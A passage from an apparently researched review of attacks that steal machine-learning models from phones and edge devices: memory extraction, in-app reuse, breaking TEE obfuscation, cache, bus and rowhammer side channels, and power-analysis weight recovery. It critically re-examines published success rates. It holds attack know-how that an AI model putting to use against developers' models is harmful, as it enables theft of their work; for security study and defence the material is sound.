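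Language models make separate delivery more attractive because they are so large. A model with 2 billion weights takes up about 1 GB even at 4 bits per weight, roughly 600 times the median size that Xu and colleagues found in 2018. Huang, Zheng and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemma 4, which has two versions intended for phones. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, so a thief would gain nothing by copying an unmodified one, but a version that a developer had trained further would be worth more.

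None of the surveys measured how apps obtain language models or how well developers protect them. Models that come with the operating system, like those Agyemang and colleagues found on a virtual iPhone, do not appear in app packages either. A thief who installs an app that downloads its model still ends up with the file on their own phone. If the developer has not encrypted the file, copying it may be nearly as easy as unpacking the app.

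## Copying models from a running app's memory

Encryption protects a model in storage, but the app has to decrypt the model to use it. To label a photo, for example, the phone multiplies the pixel values by the model's weights, which it cannot do while the weights are encrypted in the ordinary way. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Nayan and colleagues consider them far too slow to be practical. The app therefore normally keeps a readable copy of the model in memory while using it, and memory attacks target this copy.

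The best-known claim about this attack, from the abstract of the paper by Sun and colleagues, is that it works on 66% of apps with protected models. That figure leaves out every app in which the team could not get the model to run. With those apps included, the team succeeded with 22% of the apps they tried, and a later study succeeded with 19%. Nayan and colleagues tried ten models and recovered none.

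### How ModelXtractor finds the decrypted copy

Sun and colleagues built a tool called ModelXtractor to simulate a thief with some knowledge but no exceptional skill. The thief uses an instrumentation tool, which inserts code into a running app, to see what the app puts in memory.

An attacker first has to get the app to load its model. Apps often do this only when someone uses the feature that depends on the model, so the attacker has to reach, for example, the screen where a loan app scans an identity card.

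ModelXtractor then monitors how the app uses memory. By default, it copies each large block of memory just before the app releases it, because by then the app has finished loading and decrypting the model. If that fails, it has four alternatives, such as copying all of the app's working memory or monitoring the functions that load or decrypt models.

The thief still has to find where the model begins and ends in the copied data. Models in common formats contain recognisable text, such as layer names or a format version. For unknown formats, ModelXtractor looks for a block the same size as the encrypted file, because programmers almost always reserve that much space for the decrypted copy. It also uses public software to check that what it finds is a valid model.

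Sun and colleagues describe 15 of the models they extracted, 12 of which needed only the default method. Extra encryption did not help much. One loan app encrypted each model, bundled the encrypted files and encrypted the bundle again, but the decrypted models still ended up in memory. Another app ran its model through encrypted code in a built-in web browser. This defeated the default method, but the team found the model by searching a copy of the app's memory.

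### Where the 66% comes from

Sun and colleagues found 866 apps with encrypted models. They tried ModelXtractor on 82 of them, 23 from Google Play and 59 from Chinese stores. They triggered the model in 29 apps and extracted it from 18.

The paper reports 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%. Its breakdown by framework adds up to 19 successes among 30 triggered models, perhaps because one app appears twice. The published percentage may mix the two counts, since 19 out of 29 is 66%.

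The choice of denominator matters much more than this slip. The attack succeeded in 62% of cases where the model was running, but in only 22% (18 of 82) of protected apps overall. Many of the Chinese apps required a local phone number or bank account, which the researchers did not have. An attacker living in China may have both, so their chances with such an app could be closer to 62%.

One successful extraction can also affect many apps. Sun and colleagues estimate that the models they extracted appear, with the same protection, in 347 apps in total. That is 40% of the 866, although the paper gives 43%. The team did not run the attack on all 347.

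### Ten attempts without a success

ModelXtractor is suited to models in two file formats, ProtoBuf and FlatBuffer, which Google's TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite use. Of the roughly 3,000 unique models Nayan and colleagues had collected, only 27 were encrypted and in one of these formats. Each attempt takes a lot of manual work, so they tested the tool on 10 of the 27, chosen at random. They did not recover a complete and useful model from any of the 10.

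Some apps blocked instrumentation, and others never triggered the model. Some required a phone number from a country where the team could not get one, and banking apps required a local bank account. The team also had trouble telling where a model started and ended in memory. They do not report how many of the ten models failed for each reason, so we don't know how many ever ran. If none did, the trial did not test how well the apps protect a model in memory.

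Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate. If the attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures is

(1 − p)¹⁰

The chance of ten failures falls to 2.5% when the success rate is about 31%, which is the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval. The result is therefore compatible with any success rate from zero to about 31%. It is not compatible with 66%, because the chance of ten failures would then be about 2 in 100,000. At 22%, the chance is about 8%, so much of the apparent contradiction disappears once both studies count the apps that never ran their models.

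Some of the difference between the two studies remains when the comparison is limited to TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite, the frameworks whose formats Nayan and colleagues tested. Sun and colleagues extracted five of the six such models they tried in the earlier study, while Nayan and colleagues extracted none of ten. If the two sets of models had been equally easy to extract, the chance of all five successes falling in the earlier set would be less than 1 in 700.

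The procedures differed in ways that could explain this. Sun and colleagues chose the Chinese apps for popularity and variety, whereas Nayan and colleagues drew models at random. When the default method failed on an app, Sun and colleagues sometimes investigated by hand and switched to another method. It is unclear how much Nayan and colleagues did this. Their apps were also newer, from 2020 to 2023, and they expect ModelXtractor to work less well as new frameworks appear. Inexperience with the tool is an unlikely explanation, because Ruimin Sun co-wrote both papers.

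The review marks the ModelXtractor paper as reproduced, but that entry also covers ModelXRay, which scans app packages. Nayan and colleagues do not report repeating the memory attack on any of the 18 apps where it had worked. It is therefore still unknown whether the original result reproduces, and the ten-model trial tests whether the attack transfers.

### A second tool with a similar success rate

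*Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents AdvDroid, a tool that analyses an app's code to find where the app loads the model. It tries to work out which taps and screens lead there, and copies the model once the app has loaded it. This approach relies less on recognising a model among unlabelled data in memory.

Extraction succeeded on 241 of 246 unprotected apps (98%) but only 13 of 70 protected ones (19%). Of the 57 protected apps where it failed, 34 used encryption and 23 used obfuscation. At a 19% success rate, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 13%, so this result is consistent with the later trial.

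The rate is higher when counted by model. Deng and colleagues extracted 27 of 60 unique protected models, or 45%. The two figures differ because the models they failed to extract averaged about four copies each in the collection, compared with 1.3 for those they extracted. Nayan and colleagues also sampled unique models, and if each had a 45% chance of being extracted, all ten of their attempts would fail only about 1 time in 400. AdvDroid might therefore have recovered some of the models that ModelXtractor missed.

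Nayan and colleagues agreed and called the approach a good complement to ModelXtractor, but wrote that its code was not available. *The overview of Advdroid Tool*, an undated web page that may be newer than their review, now lists the commands for running the tool and a packaged version of the software.

Deng and colleagues did not try to extract models in the closed formats of SenseTime and Megvii, the company behind Face++, because other software cannot run them. Most of the models that Sun and colleagues reported extracting were SenseTime's, so the two studies cover rather different targets.

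### Using a model without copying it

A thief may not need to copy the model if they can make the app run it. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) automated this for 1,511 popular Google Play apps and got correct results from the models in 1,250 of them (83%).

One published attack uses a tool that finds the functions the rest of the app calls to use the model. The tool works out what order to call them in and what information each one needs, then calls them inside the running app with inputs the attacker chooses. The app itself checks the licence, decrypts the model and prepares the input. One finance app uses face recognition to log customers in. A thief without an account could not normally get the app to examine a photo of their choice, but this method lets them call the face-recognition functions directly.

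A successful extraction attack gives the thief a model file that they can run elsewhere, retrain or sell. Reuse lets them query the model, but they do not learn its weights and still need the app. Reuse is easier, though, because the thief does not have to understand the model's format. Ren and colleagues managed it with 92% of apps whose models were in custom formats.

The tool still worked less often on apps with encrypted models, succeeding on 38 of 85 (45%), and the paper does not fully explain why. The team had identified 2,207 apps with models, but cut the list to 1,511 by removing those that crashed, had garbled code or offered no recognisable AI feature. Like the 62% for ModelXtractor, the 83% therefore leaves out some apps on which an attacker would fail.

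| Study | Aim | What the percentage refers to | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Extract the model | 29 apps whose model ran | 62% |
| Sun and colleagues | Extract the model | All 82 apps tried | 22% |
| Deng and colleagues | Extract the model | 70 protected apps | 19% |
| Deng and colleagues | Extract the model | 60 unique protected models | 45% |
| Nayan and colleagues | Extract the model | 10 unique encrypted models | 0% |
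| Ren and colleagues | Use it inside the app | 85 apps with encrypted models | 45% |
| Ren and colleagues | Use it inside the app | All 1,511 apps | 83% |

The 1,250 apps are not evidence that anyone can extract the models inside them, although Huang, Zheng and colleagues list DeMistify as a model-stealing attack alongside ModelXtractor and AdvDroid. Their classification is reasonable from the owner's point of view, because a thief could run the app on a server and sell access to the model without copying it. Reuse also makes query attacks easier, since the attacker can query the model as many times as they like. Ren and colleagues trained a substitute for a smile detector this way, then altered photos to fool the substitute. With 3,000 training photos, 11% of the altered photos also fooled the original, and with 24,000, 42% did.

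### Keeping the model in a TEE

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can block a memory attack because even the phone's operating system cannot read the TEE's memory. Running the whole model there is the simplest approach, but TEEs have little memory and usually cannot use the phone's graphics processor (GPU), which does the arithmetic much faster. Sun and colleagues found that 54% of apps with on-device models used GPU acceleration, and these apps could become much slower if their models ran entirely in a TEE.

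Many researchers therefore split the model. Most of the work in a neural network is linear operations, which multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. According to *ShadowNet* (2020), the linear layers of MobileNet, a common image model for phones, hold about 95% of the parameters and take 99% of the running time. ShadowNet disguises the weights of these layers and sends them to the GPU. The remaining layers stay in the TEE, which also removes the effect of the disguise from the GPU's output.

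Multiplying the weights by a secret number is a simple way to do this. Suppose that one output of a layer uses the weights 2 and 3, and both inputs are 1, so the correct answer is 5. The TEE multiplies the weights by 4 and gives the GPU 8 and 12. The GPU calculates 20, and the TEE divides by 4 to get 5. In general, if X is the input, W the real weights and W̃ the disguised ones, the GPU computes XW̃ and the TEE applies a cheap correction R such that

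R(XW̃) = XW

Nayan and colleagues reproduced ShadowNet's results with MobileNet, AlexNet and MiniVGG, three of the models from the original paper. They used software that emulates a TEE, so they could test whether the divided model gives the right answers but not how fast or secure it would be on a real phone.

They found the set-up unexpectedly laborious because they had to prepare the model, choose a disguise, split the model by a set of rules, generate the weights for the TEE, and write a program for each side. They did not manage to test any models from real apps. The version for a real TEE supports only TensorFlow Lite, and its developers tested it on only one type of development board. App developers who don't encrypt their files are unlikely to take on this much work.

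### Whether splitting a model protects it

*Amulet* (2025), which proposes a different TEE method, reports that other researchers have since found serious security flaws in schemes like ShadowNet. One attack undoes the disguise by comparing and grouping similar pieces of the disguised weights.

Some systems put only selected parts of the model in the TEE and leave the rest readable, without disguising it. *TensorShield* (2025) argues that earlier such systems often failed to protect the parts that matter most for security, and proposes a better way to choose them. The exposed part is still a concern because it contains some of what the model learned, as *Amulet* points out.

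Newer methods of disguising language models have also failed. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) presents an attack on one of them, ArrowCloak. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that ArrowCloak shares a weakness with several other schemes, including TSQP and LoRO, both from 2025.

They found that these schemes combine four basic operations on a table of weights: shuffling its columns, multiplying each column by a secret number, changing a few scattered entries, and adding a mask with a simple mathematical structure. Because the operations are simple, the TEE can correct for them with little computation, but they also leave clues. A column of weights is like an arrow with a length and a direction. Multiplying it by a number changes its length but not the line it points along, and shuffling changes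 only its position in the table. Changing a few entries barely affects the direction, and the mask hides it only partly.

An attacker can use these clues if the owner trained a public model further to make the private one, as developers often do. The columns of the two models then still resemble each other. Collapse, an attack by Zhou and colleagues, matches the columns, removes most of the disguise and repairs the remaining damage with a little extra training. This training needs labelled examples, typically fewer than 1% as many as the owner used, which the attacker collects by querying the protected model.

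Many schemes change their secret numbers regularly so that an attacker cannot learn more by watching for longer. But each change produces another masked version of the same weights, and Collapse compares several of these versions to help remove the mask.

The attack produces a close substitute, not an exact copy of the weights. Zhou and colleagues tested it on four models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They assume the attacker fully controls the device, can record everything that passes between the TEE and the GPU, and can identify the public model. A model that a company trained from scratch would presumably be harder to attack because the attacker would have no public version to compare it with. The attack also does not apply to a model that stays entirely inside the TEE.

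Zhou and colleagues also propose two operations that mix the rows and columns more thoroughly. With these added, the substitutes were on average no more accurate than those an attacker could build without seeing any weights. But they tested the new disguise only against the existing version of Collapse, not one adapted to defeat it, and they do not claim that it is secure in general.

These schemes may be rare in real apps. Deng and colleagues collected apps in 2020 and 2021 and found none that disguised its weights or kept part of its model in a TEE. One vendor told Sun and colleagues that it was waiting for hardware support before encrypting its models.

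## Inferring a model from cache and memory traffic

A TEE can stop an attacker from copying a model out of memory, but the model still shares hardware with other programs. An attacker who cannot read the weights may still see how much data moves, which addresses it goes to and how long each step takes. Zhao and colleagues identify cache and memory access patterns as the main leak that attackers can observe with software alone.

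In the original experiments, attacks of this kind recovered the architecture of well-known image networks with few errors, and one recovered enough of the weights to train a close imitation. Nayan and colleagues could not get two of these attacks, DeepSniffer and DeepSteal, to work on models from real apps, mostly because of software problems. The bigger obstacle to stealing models from phones this way is that both attacks rely on hardware or conditions rarely found on phones.

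### Why layers leave traces

A neural network runs one layer at a time. Each layer reads its input and its weights from memory, does its arithmetic and writes a result, which a later layer reads. Different types of layer read and write data in different proportions. A ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero, writes exactly as much as it reads. A pooling layer shrinks its input, so it writes less than it reads.

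One way for an attacker to observe this traffic is to run a program on the same machine as the model, which researchers call co-location. Programs on one processor share parts of its cache, so an attacker can use one to detect some of what the others do. In Flush+Reload, the attacker removes a piece of a shared software library from the cache, waits, and times how long it takes to load again. A quick load means that another program used that piece in the meantime. If the piece contains the code for a certain type of layer, the attacker knows that such a layer has just run. In Prime+Probe, which doesn't require a shared library, the attacker fills part of the cache with their own data and later checks what the other program pushed out.

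The other way is to attach equipment to a bus, the set of wires that carries data between components. This shows the address and time of every read and write, but it requires physical access to the device.

### How DeepSniffer reconstructs a network

DeepSniffer takes the second route. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) imagine an attacker who opens up one device and uses what they learn to attack every other device with the same model. The target is a computer in which a PCIe bus connects the main processor to a separate GPU, as in many self-driving systems. The attacker sees only addresses and the timing and size of transfers, so encrypting the data does not prevent the attack.

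The attacker must first work out the sequence of layers. A GPU runs each layer as one or more small programs called kernels. A convolution layer, which slides a filter over an image, can take dozens of kernels, and the software chooses among seven ways of computing it. The attacker therefore sees a long series of kernels with no obvious boundaries between layers.

For each kernel, the attack records six features: how long it ran, how much it read, how much it wrote, the ratio of reads to writes, the ratio of input to output, and how far back in the series its input data was produced. Using only these features, Hu and colleagues misidentified about 30% of kernels.

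They improved on this with a method from speech recognition. Layers follow each other in predictable orders, so the surrounding layers can help identify an unclear one, just as the rest of a sentence often helps a listener guess a misheard word. A fully connected layer seldom comes straight after a convolution, for example, because both are linear and there is little point in doing two in a row. The team randomly generated 8,500 networks, kept a fifth for validation, and trained a predictor on kernel traces from the rest. The predictor takes a sequence of kernels and outputs the most likely sequence of layers.

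The second step finds how the layers are connected. Intermediate results are the only data that the network writes and then reads back, so if the ninth layer reads an address that the fourth layer wrote, the fourth feeds into the ninth.

The last step estimates sizes. ReLU layers find almost none of their input in the cache, so the traffic on the bus is close to the true size of the data. That size is also the output size of the layer before and the input size of the layer after, which lets the attacker work outwards through the network. For a convolution, the height of the output is

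OH = ⌊(IH + 2P − K) / S⌋ + 1

where IH is the height of the input, K the size of the filter, P the width of the border added around the image and S the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. The brackets mean rounding down. An input 224 pixels high gives an output of 112 with K = 7, P = 3 and S = 2, but also with K = 3, P = 1 and S = 2. The attacker therefore ends up with a shortlist of similar networks, not one certain answer.

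### DeepSniffer's results and its re-test

Hu and colleagues measured errors by counting the layers they had to add, remove or change to correct the predicted sequence, then dividing by the number of layers in the true sequence. The error rate was 1.7% for VGG19, 4.0% for ResNet34 and 13.2% for the much more complex NASNet-Large. In a full demonstration on ResNet18, the predictor missed one normalisation layer and added one ReLU that wasn't there. Neither mistake affects the size estimates, because these layers don't change the size of the data.

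The team then built substitutes for ResNet18 from the recovered architecture and used them to alter images so that ResNet18 would give a particular wrong answer. This worked 75.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% for substitutes from unrelated families. But substitutes based on other ResNets achieved 43%, so an attacker could get a good part of the benefit by guessing the right family.

The team emulated the bus tap with nvprof, Nvidia's tool for measuring the performance of programs on its GPUs, rather than physically tapping a bus. They ran the networks on an Nvidia K40, a data-centre card. Adding random errors of 30% to the read and write volumes raised the predictor's error rate on validation networks from about 8% to 16%. This suggests that the analysis could tolerate an imperfect tap, but the published figures don't show how well a physical one would work.

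Nayan and colleagues successfully reproduced DeepSniffer, but their reproduction has the same gap. They write that DeepSniffer does not depend on specialised hardware. That is true of the emulated version, which uses Nvidia's profiler, but an attacker cannot simply run that profiler on a locked device.

Even if the log files had been compatible, the test on models from real apps would have been rather artificial. DeepSniffer takes models in checkpoint formats, which developers mainly use during training, and its measuring tool works on Nvidia GPUs, which phones almost never have. A successful run would have shown that the predictor can recognise an app's model on a server GPU rather than on a phone.

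Nayan and colleagues also point out that the predictor may need retraining for each device, which is a limit of the attack itself. The predictor learns how one combination of GPU, driver and software library turns layers into kernels, and another combination produces different kernels. An attacker can retrain it by buying the same device and running their own networks on it, but has to repeat the work for each new target.

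The original predictor could also recognize only seven types of layer, enough for the image networks of the time. Hu and colleagues say that others are easy to add, but they did not test this. Sparse models, which have many zeros among their weights or intermediate results, are a harder problem. Nayan and colleagues note that the amount of data these models transfer no longer matches the size of their layers, which undermines the last step. A later attack, HuffDuff, is meant to solve this by timing the chip as it compresses intermediate results.

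### How DeepSteal reads bits it cannot access

*DeepSteal*, by Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021), goes further and recovers part of the weights. It relies on a hardware fault called rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. If a program accesses the same rows often enough, charge leaks from cells in a neighbouring row, and some bits there flip.

A weak memory cell that holds 0 tends to flip to 1 only if the bits directly above and below it are both 1. The attacker arranges for a piece of the model to land next to a weak cell in their own memory, hammers the rows, and checks whether the cell flipped. If it did, the model's bit was a 1. In the original attack, the flips occur in the attacker's memory and the model stays intact, although Nayan and colleagues describe the attack as flipping bits in the memory that stores the model.

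Each reading reveals one bit, and some weights never end up next to a weak cell. The attacker therefore concentrates on the most significant bit of each weight, which narrows down its value the most. In a signed 8-bit number, for example, a first bit of 0 means the weight lies between 0 and 127. If the first three bits are 010, it lies between 64 and 95.

The attacker then trains a substitute with the same architecture. Ordinary training adjusts the weights only to reduce mistakes on the training examples. DeepSteal adds a penalty that pulls each weight towards the middle of the range that its leaked bits allow, which would be about 80 in the last example. This steers the training towards the original network, and the examples help to estimate what did not leak.

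Rakin and colleagues tested this on the ResNet-18, ResNet-34, Wide-ResNet-28 and VGG-11 network designs. On ResNet-18, about 4,000 rounds of hammering recovered 90% of the most significant bits. The table gives the results for three of the networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Substitute, architecture only | Substitute with leaked bits | Fidelity with leaked bits | Days of hammering |
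|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 73.2% | 89.6% | 91.6% | 10.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 93.1% | 72.2% | 90.2% | 91.8% | 17.4 |
| VGG-11 | 90.0% | 70.8% | 84.6% | 86.2% | 10.4 |

The ResNet figures use only the most significant bits. The attack on VGG-11, a much larger model, worked better with all the leaked bits. Images altered using the substitute to fool the original ResNet-18 cut its accuracy to 1.6%, compared with 61.3% when the attacker knew only the architecture.

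An attacker who stops early gains much less. After 1,500 rounds, or 3.9 days, the ResNet-18 substitute reached 76.6% accuracy, about three points higher than without any leaked bits.

The attacker must already know the architecture, including the size of each layer, and have up to 10% of the labelled training data. They must also run a program on the same machine, though it needs no special privileges or access to the model's outputs. Rakin and colleagues assumed a shared cloud server and ran their experiments on DDR3, an older type of PC memory. They argue that DDR4 is vulnerable too because others have produced similar bit flips in it, but they did not run DeepSteal on it.

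### What the DeepSteal re-test shows

Nayan and colleagues report that they could not run real models with DeepSteal because only four outdated "hardware architectures" were available. The original DeepSteal paper has four network architectures, so the review probably means those. If so, the released code has templates for only those four and can't train substitutes for other designs, but a programmer who knows the victim's architecture could add it to the code.

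If the review reproduced only DeepSteal's training stage, it did not confirm that the harder part, reading the bits out of memory, works. The failed attempt on real models did not test that part either, because the team never got as far as hammering memory that held an app's model.

### Which assumptions hold on a phone

DeepRecon and Cache Telepathy are cache attacks. According to Nayan and colleagues, DeepRecon tracks which library functions the model calls and rebuilds the architecture from them, while Cache Telepathy also recovers details such as the number of neurons in a layer and the size of its filters. Both require the attacker's program to share memory with the victim's. Hermes reads unencrypted data on the PCIe bus and recovers the whole model, including its weights, if the snooping device can store enough of the traffic.

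The PCIe attacks are the least suited to phones, because a phone's main processor and GPU normally sit on one chip and share memory, with no PCIe bus between them to tap. This rules out Hermes as published, and also DeepSniffer, which relies partly on PCIe events. Both remain relevant to cars and PCs with separate graphics cards.

Nayan and colleagues doubt that these attacks are practical, because the attacker has to run code on the same device as the model and then store or send out large logs, which increases the risk of discovery. That is a good objection when the model is on a cloud server or someone else's phone, but not when attackers use their own phones, because nobody else is there to notice the logs.

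Shared memory is harder to get because Android apps often include their own copy of a machine-learning library, which a second app would not automatically share. An attacker with full control of the phone could probably arrange the sharing, but could also try a memory attack, which would give them the weights as well. A cache attack makes sense mainly when the model is in a TEE or the attacker can't get full control.

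DeepSteal is also harder to use on phones because it takes days. The model has to run in every round so that its weights land in the right places in memory, and then stay loaded while the attacker hammers. A cloud server keeps its model loaded while the service runs, but a phone app may load its model for only a few seconds to scan a card, so the attacker would have to keep triggering it for more than a week. Rakin and colleagues suggest that a TEE could defeat the attack by encrypting the model's memory, since the attacker would recover only encrypted bits. A TEE that blocks access without encrypting its memory would not give the same protection.

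### Attacks on phone-class hardware

Some newer work uses hardware much closer to a phone's. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2024 attack on the Mali-G52, a GPU that Arm designed for phones and other small devices. The attack targeted models compiled with TVM, a neural network compiler that can produce a profile listing each operation and its duration. The attack sorts these durations into ranges, so that small variations between runs don't matter, and infers the model's architecture from the pattern. It was 100% accurate when the compiler's optimisation level was fixed, and 97.2% accurate when the names of the operations were obfuscated.

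This is stronger evidence about phones than DeepSniffer's results, because the timings come from a mobile GPU. It also shows that renaming operations offers little protection if their durations are still visible. But the attacker has to obtain the timing profile, which apps have no reason to expose. The models also have to be compiled with TVM, whereas the surveys of real apps mostly found ordinary model files. The attack doesn't recover the weights, and the review doesn't explain whether it can rebuild an unfamiliar network or only recognise one from a known set.

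On small devices, a cache attack supplements a query attack. In *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that side channels can reveal both a model's architecture and the dimensions of the images it takes. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that this information made extraction up to 5.8 times as effective as without it, and that the image dimensions mattered most. A thief who already has the app can often find those dimensions more easily, for instance by studying the code that prepares the input.

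Compiling a model does not necessarily hide it from a cache attack. Liu and colleagues (2024) examined whether compiled networks leak through side channels in shared clouds. A presentation at the security conference Black Hat (2024) described a Prime+Probe attack on models compiled with the compilers TVM and Glow. The attack splits a long cache trace into layers by learning the patterns that repeat within a layer and treating a break in the pattern as a boundary. The reference database held 372 operations from 28 networks, and the test set was ResNet18 and VGG16. The presenters called the 28 networks "real-world" models, but the networks came from a public collection, so the attack was not tested on models from apps.

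Specialised AI chips have their own side channels. Attackers can target the chips through their power use and radiation, which may reveal a model's weights as well as its architecture. *No TPU Left Behind*, a 2025 paper, proposes a way to add protection to Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices.

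## Recovering weights from power and electromagnetic measurements

A chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it is processing, so an attacker who measures that power use precisely enough can work out some of the numbers. The chip's electromagnetic radiation carries much the same information. Cache and bus attacks mostly reveal a network's architecture, but these measurements can reveal the weights too. Encrypting the device's memory does not prevent this, because the chip still calculates with the decrypted weights.

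Researchers have recovered thousands of weights from a commercial graphics processor in this way. But Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from a device such as a smart camera or drone. Their simulations suggest that better measuring equipment alone will not make this possible.

### How numbers affect power use

A chip stores a number as a row of bits, and switching a bit between 0 and 1 takes a little energy. Suppose a register, a small store inside the processor, holds 6 (0110 in binary). Replacing it with 7 (0111) flips one bit, while replacing it with 9 (1001) flips all four and uses more power. Moving charges also create a magnetic field, so the attacker can hold a probe near the chip instead of connecting to its power supply.

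Attackers predict power use with one of two counts. The Hamming distance is the number of bits that flip when one value replaces another, and the Hamming weight is the number of 1s in a single value. Neither count matches a real chip's power use perfectly, but the prediction only has to rise and fall with the measurements.

In their review of physical side channels, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues divide the theft of a network into two stages. The attacker first works out the architecture from the overall shape of a trace, then uses many traces to recover the weights.

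### Reading the architecture from a trace

Differences between layers show up in power use as well as in memory traffic. On a simple processor, an attacker can sometimes see where each layer begins and count the layers from a single trace. Among the functions that a network applies between layers, ReLU and softmax differ noticeably in running time, while sigmoid and tanh take similar times but draw power differently.

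GPUs run many calculations at once, which blurs these patterns. Attackers therefore often compare the trace with those of well-known networks, or assume common design choices to fill in what they cannot see. For example, all the architecture attacks in the review assume that convolution filters are square. This is usually true, but the attacks will get a network with non-square filters wrong.

Horváth, Lauret and colleagues tested whether attackers need this assumption. If a filter of height kₕ and width k_w moves across an image of height iₕ and width i_w one pixel at a time, the number of positions C and the number of multiplications M are

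C = (iₕ − kₕ + 1)(i_w − k_w + 1)

M = kₕ × k_w × C

On a 28×28 image, a 3×4 filter has 26 × 25 = 650 positions and needs 12 multiplications at each, or 7,800 in total. A 4×3 filter has 25 × 26 positions, so it has the same totals. An attacker who only estimates the amount of work cannot tell the two filters apart. But when the team ran both on a commercial accelerator chip from Xilinx, the averaged electromagnetic traces were visibly different.

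They also compared a 1×4 filter with a 2×2 filter on a 224×224 image. The traces looked almost identical except for a slight difference in timing. This fits the formula, which gives the 2×2 filter only about 0.5% more positions. An attacker could therefore consider more kinds of network than most papers do, as long as they record examples of each to compare against. The review gives no error rate for telling such filters apart automatically.

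### Guessing the weights one at a time

A chip usually cannot add up all the products in a layer in one step, so it keeps a running total. After it multiplies input xⱼ by weight wⱼ, the new total is

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

If the attacker knows the inputs and the previous total, only the weight is unknown. They try every plausible value, calculate the total each would produce, and predict the effect on power use.

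For example, suppose the first weight is either 3 or 5, and the attacker runs the network with inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5. A weight of 3 gives the products 3, 6, 9 and 15, which contain two, two, two and four 1s in binary. A weight of 5 gives 5, 10, 15 and 25, which contain two, two, four and three. If the chip uses the most power on the last input, 3 is the better guess.

Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker needs far more than four. For each candidate weight, they calculate the correlation between the measurements T and the predictions L,

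ρ = cov(T, L) / (σ_T σ_L)

where cov is the covariance and each σ a standard deviation. They keep the candidate with the highest correlation and use it to calculate the total for the next weight.

Some candidate weights are hard to tell apart. In the example, a weight of 6 would give the same counts as 3, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits left without changing the number of 1s. This is less of a problem for later weights, because the chip adds each product to an existing total. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues note that counting the bits that flip when the total changes can work better than counting the 1s in the result.

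### What the attacker needs

To recover the weights, an attacker needs physical access to the device, an identical device to practice on, and a target without countermeasures. The attacker must also know the exact inputs and the model's architecture, and some attacks require knowledge of the chip's design.

Attackers who own the device can meet several of these conditions more easily, because they can buy a second one, open both and choose the inputs. However, an app may crop or rescale a photo before giving it to the model, and the attacker has to know the exact values the model receives. As with cache attacks, attackers who can read the device's memory have little reason to take these measurements.

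A developer can defend against these attacks by shuffling the order of the multiplications, so that the attacker no longer knows which weight a measurement belongs to, or by masking the data, which means combining it with random numbers. Both defenses slow the model down.

The attacker can choose inputs only for the first layer. The second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, which the attacker has to calculate from the weights recovered so far. Any mistake in those weights can therefore affect later guesses.

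### Whether errors build up

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues introduced correlation attacks on network weights with CSI NN in 2019. They attacked two microcontrollers, the simple processors found in household appliances, and recovered a network's layers, neurons, activation functions and weights. In *TPUXtract* (2025), a paper on a different attack, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues point out that CSI NN did not recover biases or the size of convolution filters. They also list its weight recovery on the more advanced chip as unsuccessful.

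According to Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, earlier papers assumed that an attack that succeeded on the first layer could recover the whole network. Most work on networks with ordinary weights stopped at the first layer, and many papers recovered only a single 3×3 filter, which has nine weights. Results were better for binary networks, where each weight has only two possible values, and the best attack on those recovered every weight correctly.

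In the review's simple model of how errors could grow, the errors in MobileNet's first layer are independent random numbers with variance σ². Each value in the second layer depends on 27 of them, so its error has variance 27σ². The typical error size, the square root of the variance, grows about fivefold.

This probably exaggerates the problem. The network multiplies each error by a weight before adding it to the others, so the variance is multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 27 only if the weights are about 1 in size. With weights of around 0.1, the errors would shrink. The model also leaves out operations such as ReLU, which can remove an error completely.

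Horváth, Lauret and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they trained several networks on CIFAR-10, added random noise to the weights and measured how well the networks still classified images. MobileNet's accuracy stayed above 77.80% only when the correlation between the original and noisy weights was above 0.9994. In the review, they put the best extraction accuracy so far at 99.75% and conclude that current methods cannot copy MobileNet.

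If the noise is independent of the weights, a correlation of r means that the typical error, as a share of the spread of the weights, is

√(1/r² − 1)

A correlation of 0.9994 corresponds to an error of about 3.5%, so MobileNet does require accurate weights. DenseNet-121 needed a correlation of only 0.997 to stay above 80% accuracy, which allows errors of nearly 8%. By the review's figures, the best extraction would be accurate enough to copy DenseNet-121. That network has 121 layers and MobileNet has 27, so more layers do not always make a network more sensitive to errors. Within the ResNet family, however, the deeper networks were more sensitive.

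The two percentages are only roughly comparable because the review treats a correlation of 0.9994 as an extraction accuracy of 99.94%. A correlation depends on how far off the wrong weights are, whereas an accuracy may only count how many are wrong. The simulation also added noise directly to the finished weights instead of running the attack layer by layer, so it shows how much damage a network can tolerate, not how much an attack would cause.

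The simulated attacker also did not try to repair the copy. An attacker with some training data could train the network further from the flawed weights, which may need much less data than training from scratch. Someone who only wants to find inputs that the original model gets wrong may not need an accurate copy, and according to the review, imperfect weights can still be useful for this.

### Weights from a graphics processor

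*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known attempt to move beyond simple chips. The researchers, some of whom also wrote the review, attacked the GPUs in Nvidia's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small computers for robots, cameras and similar devices.

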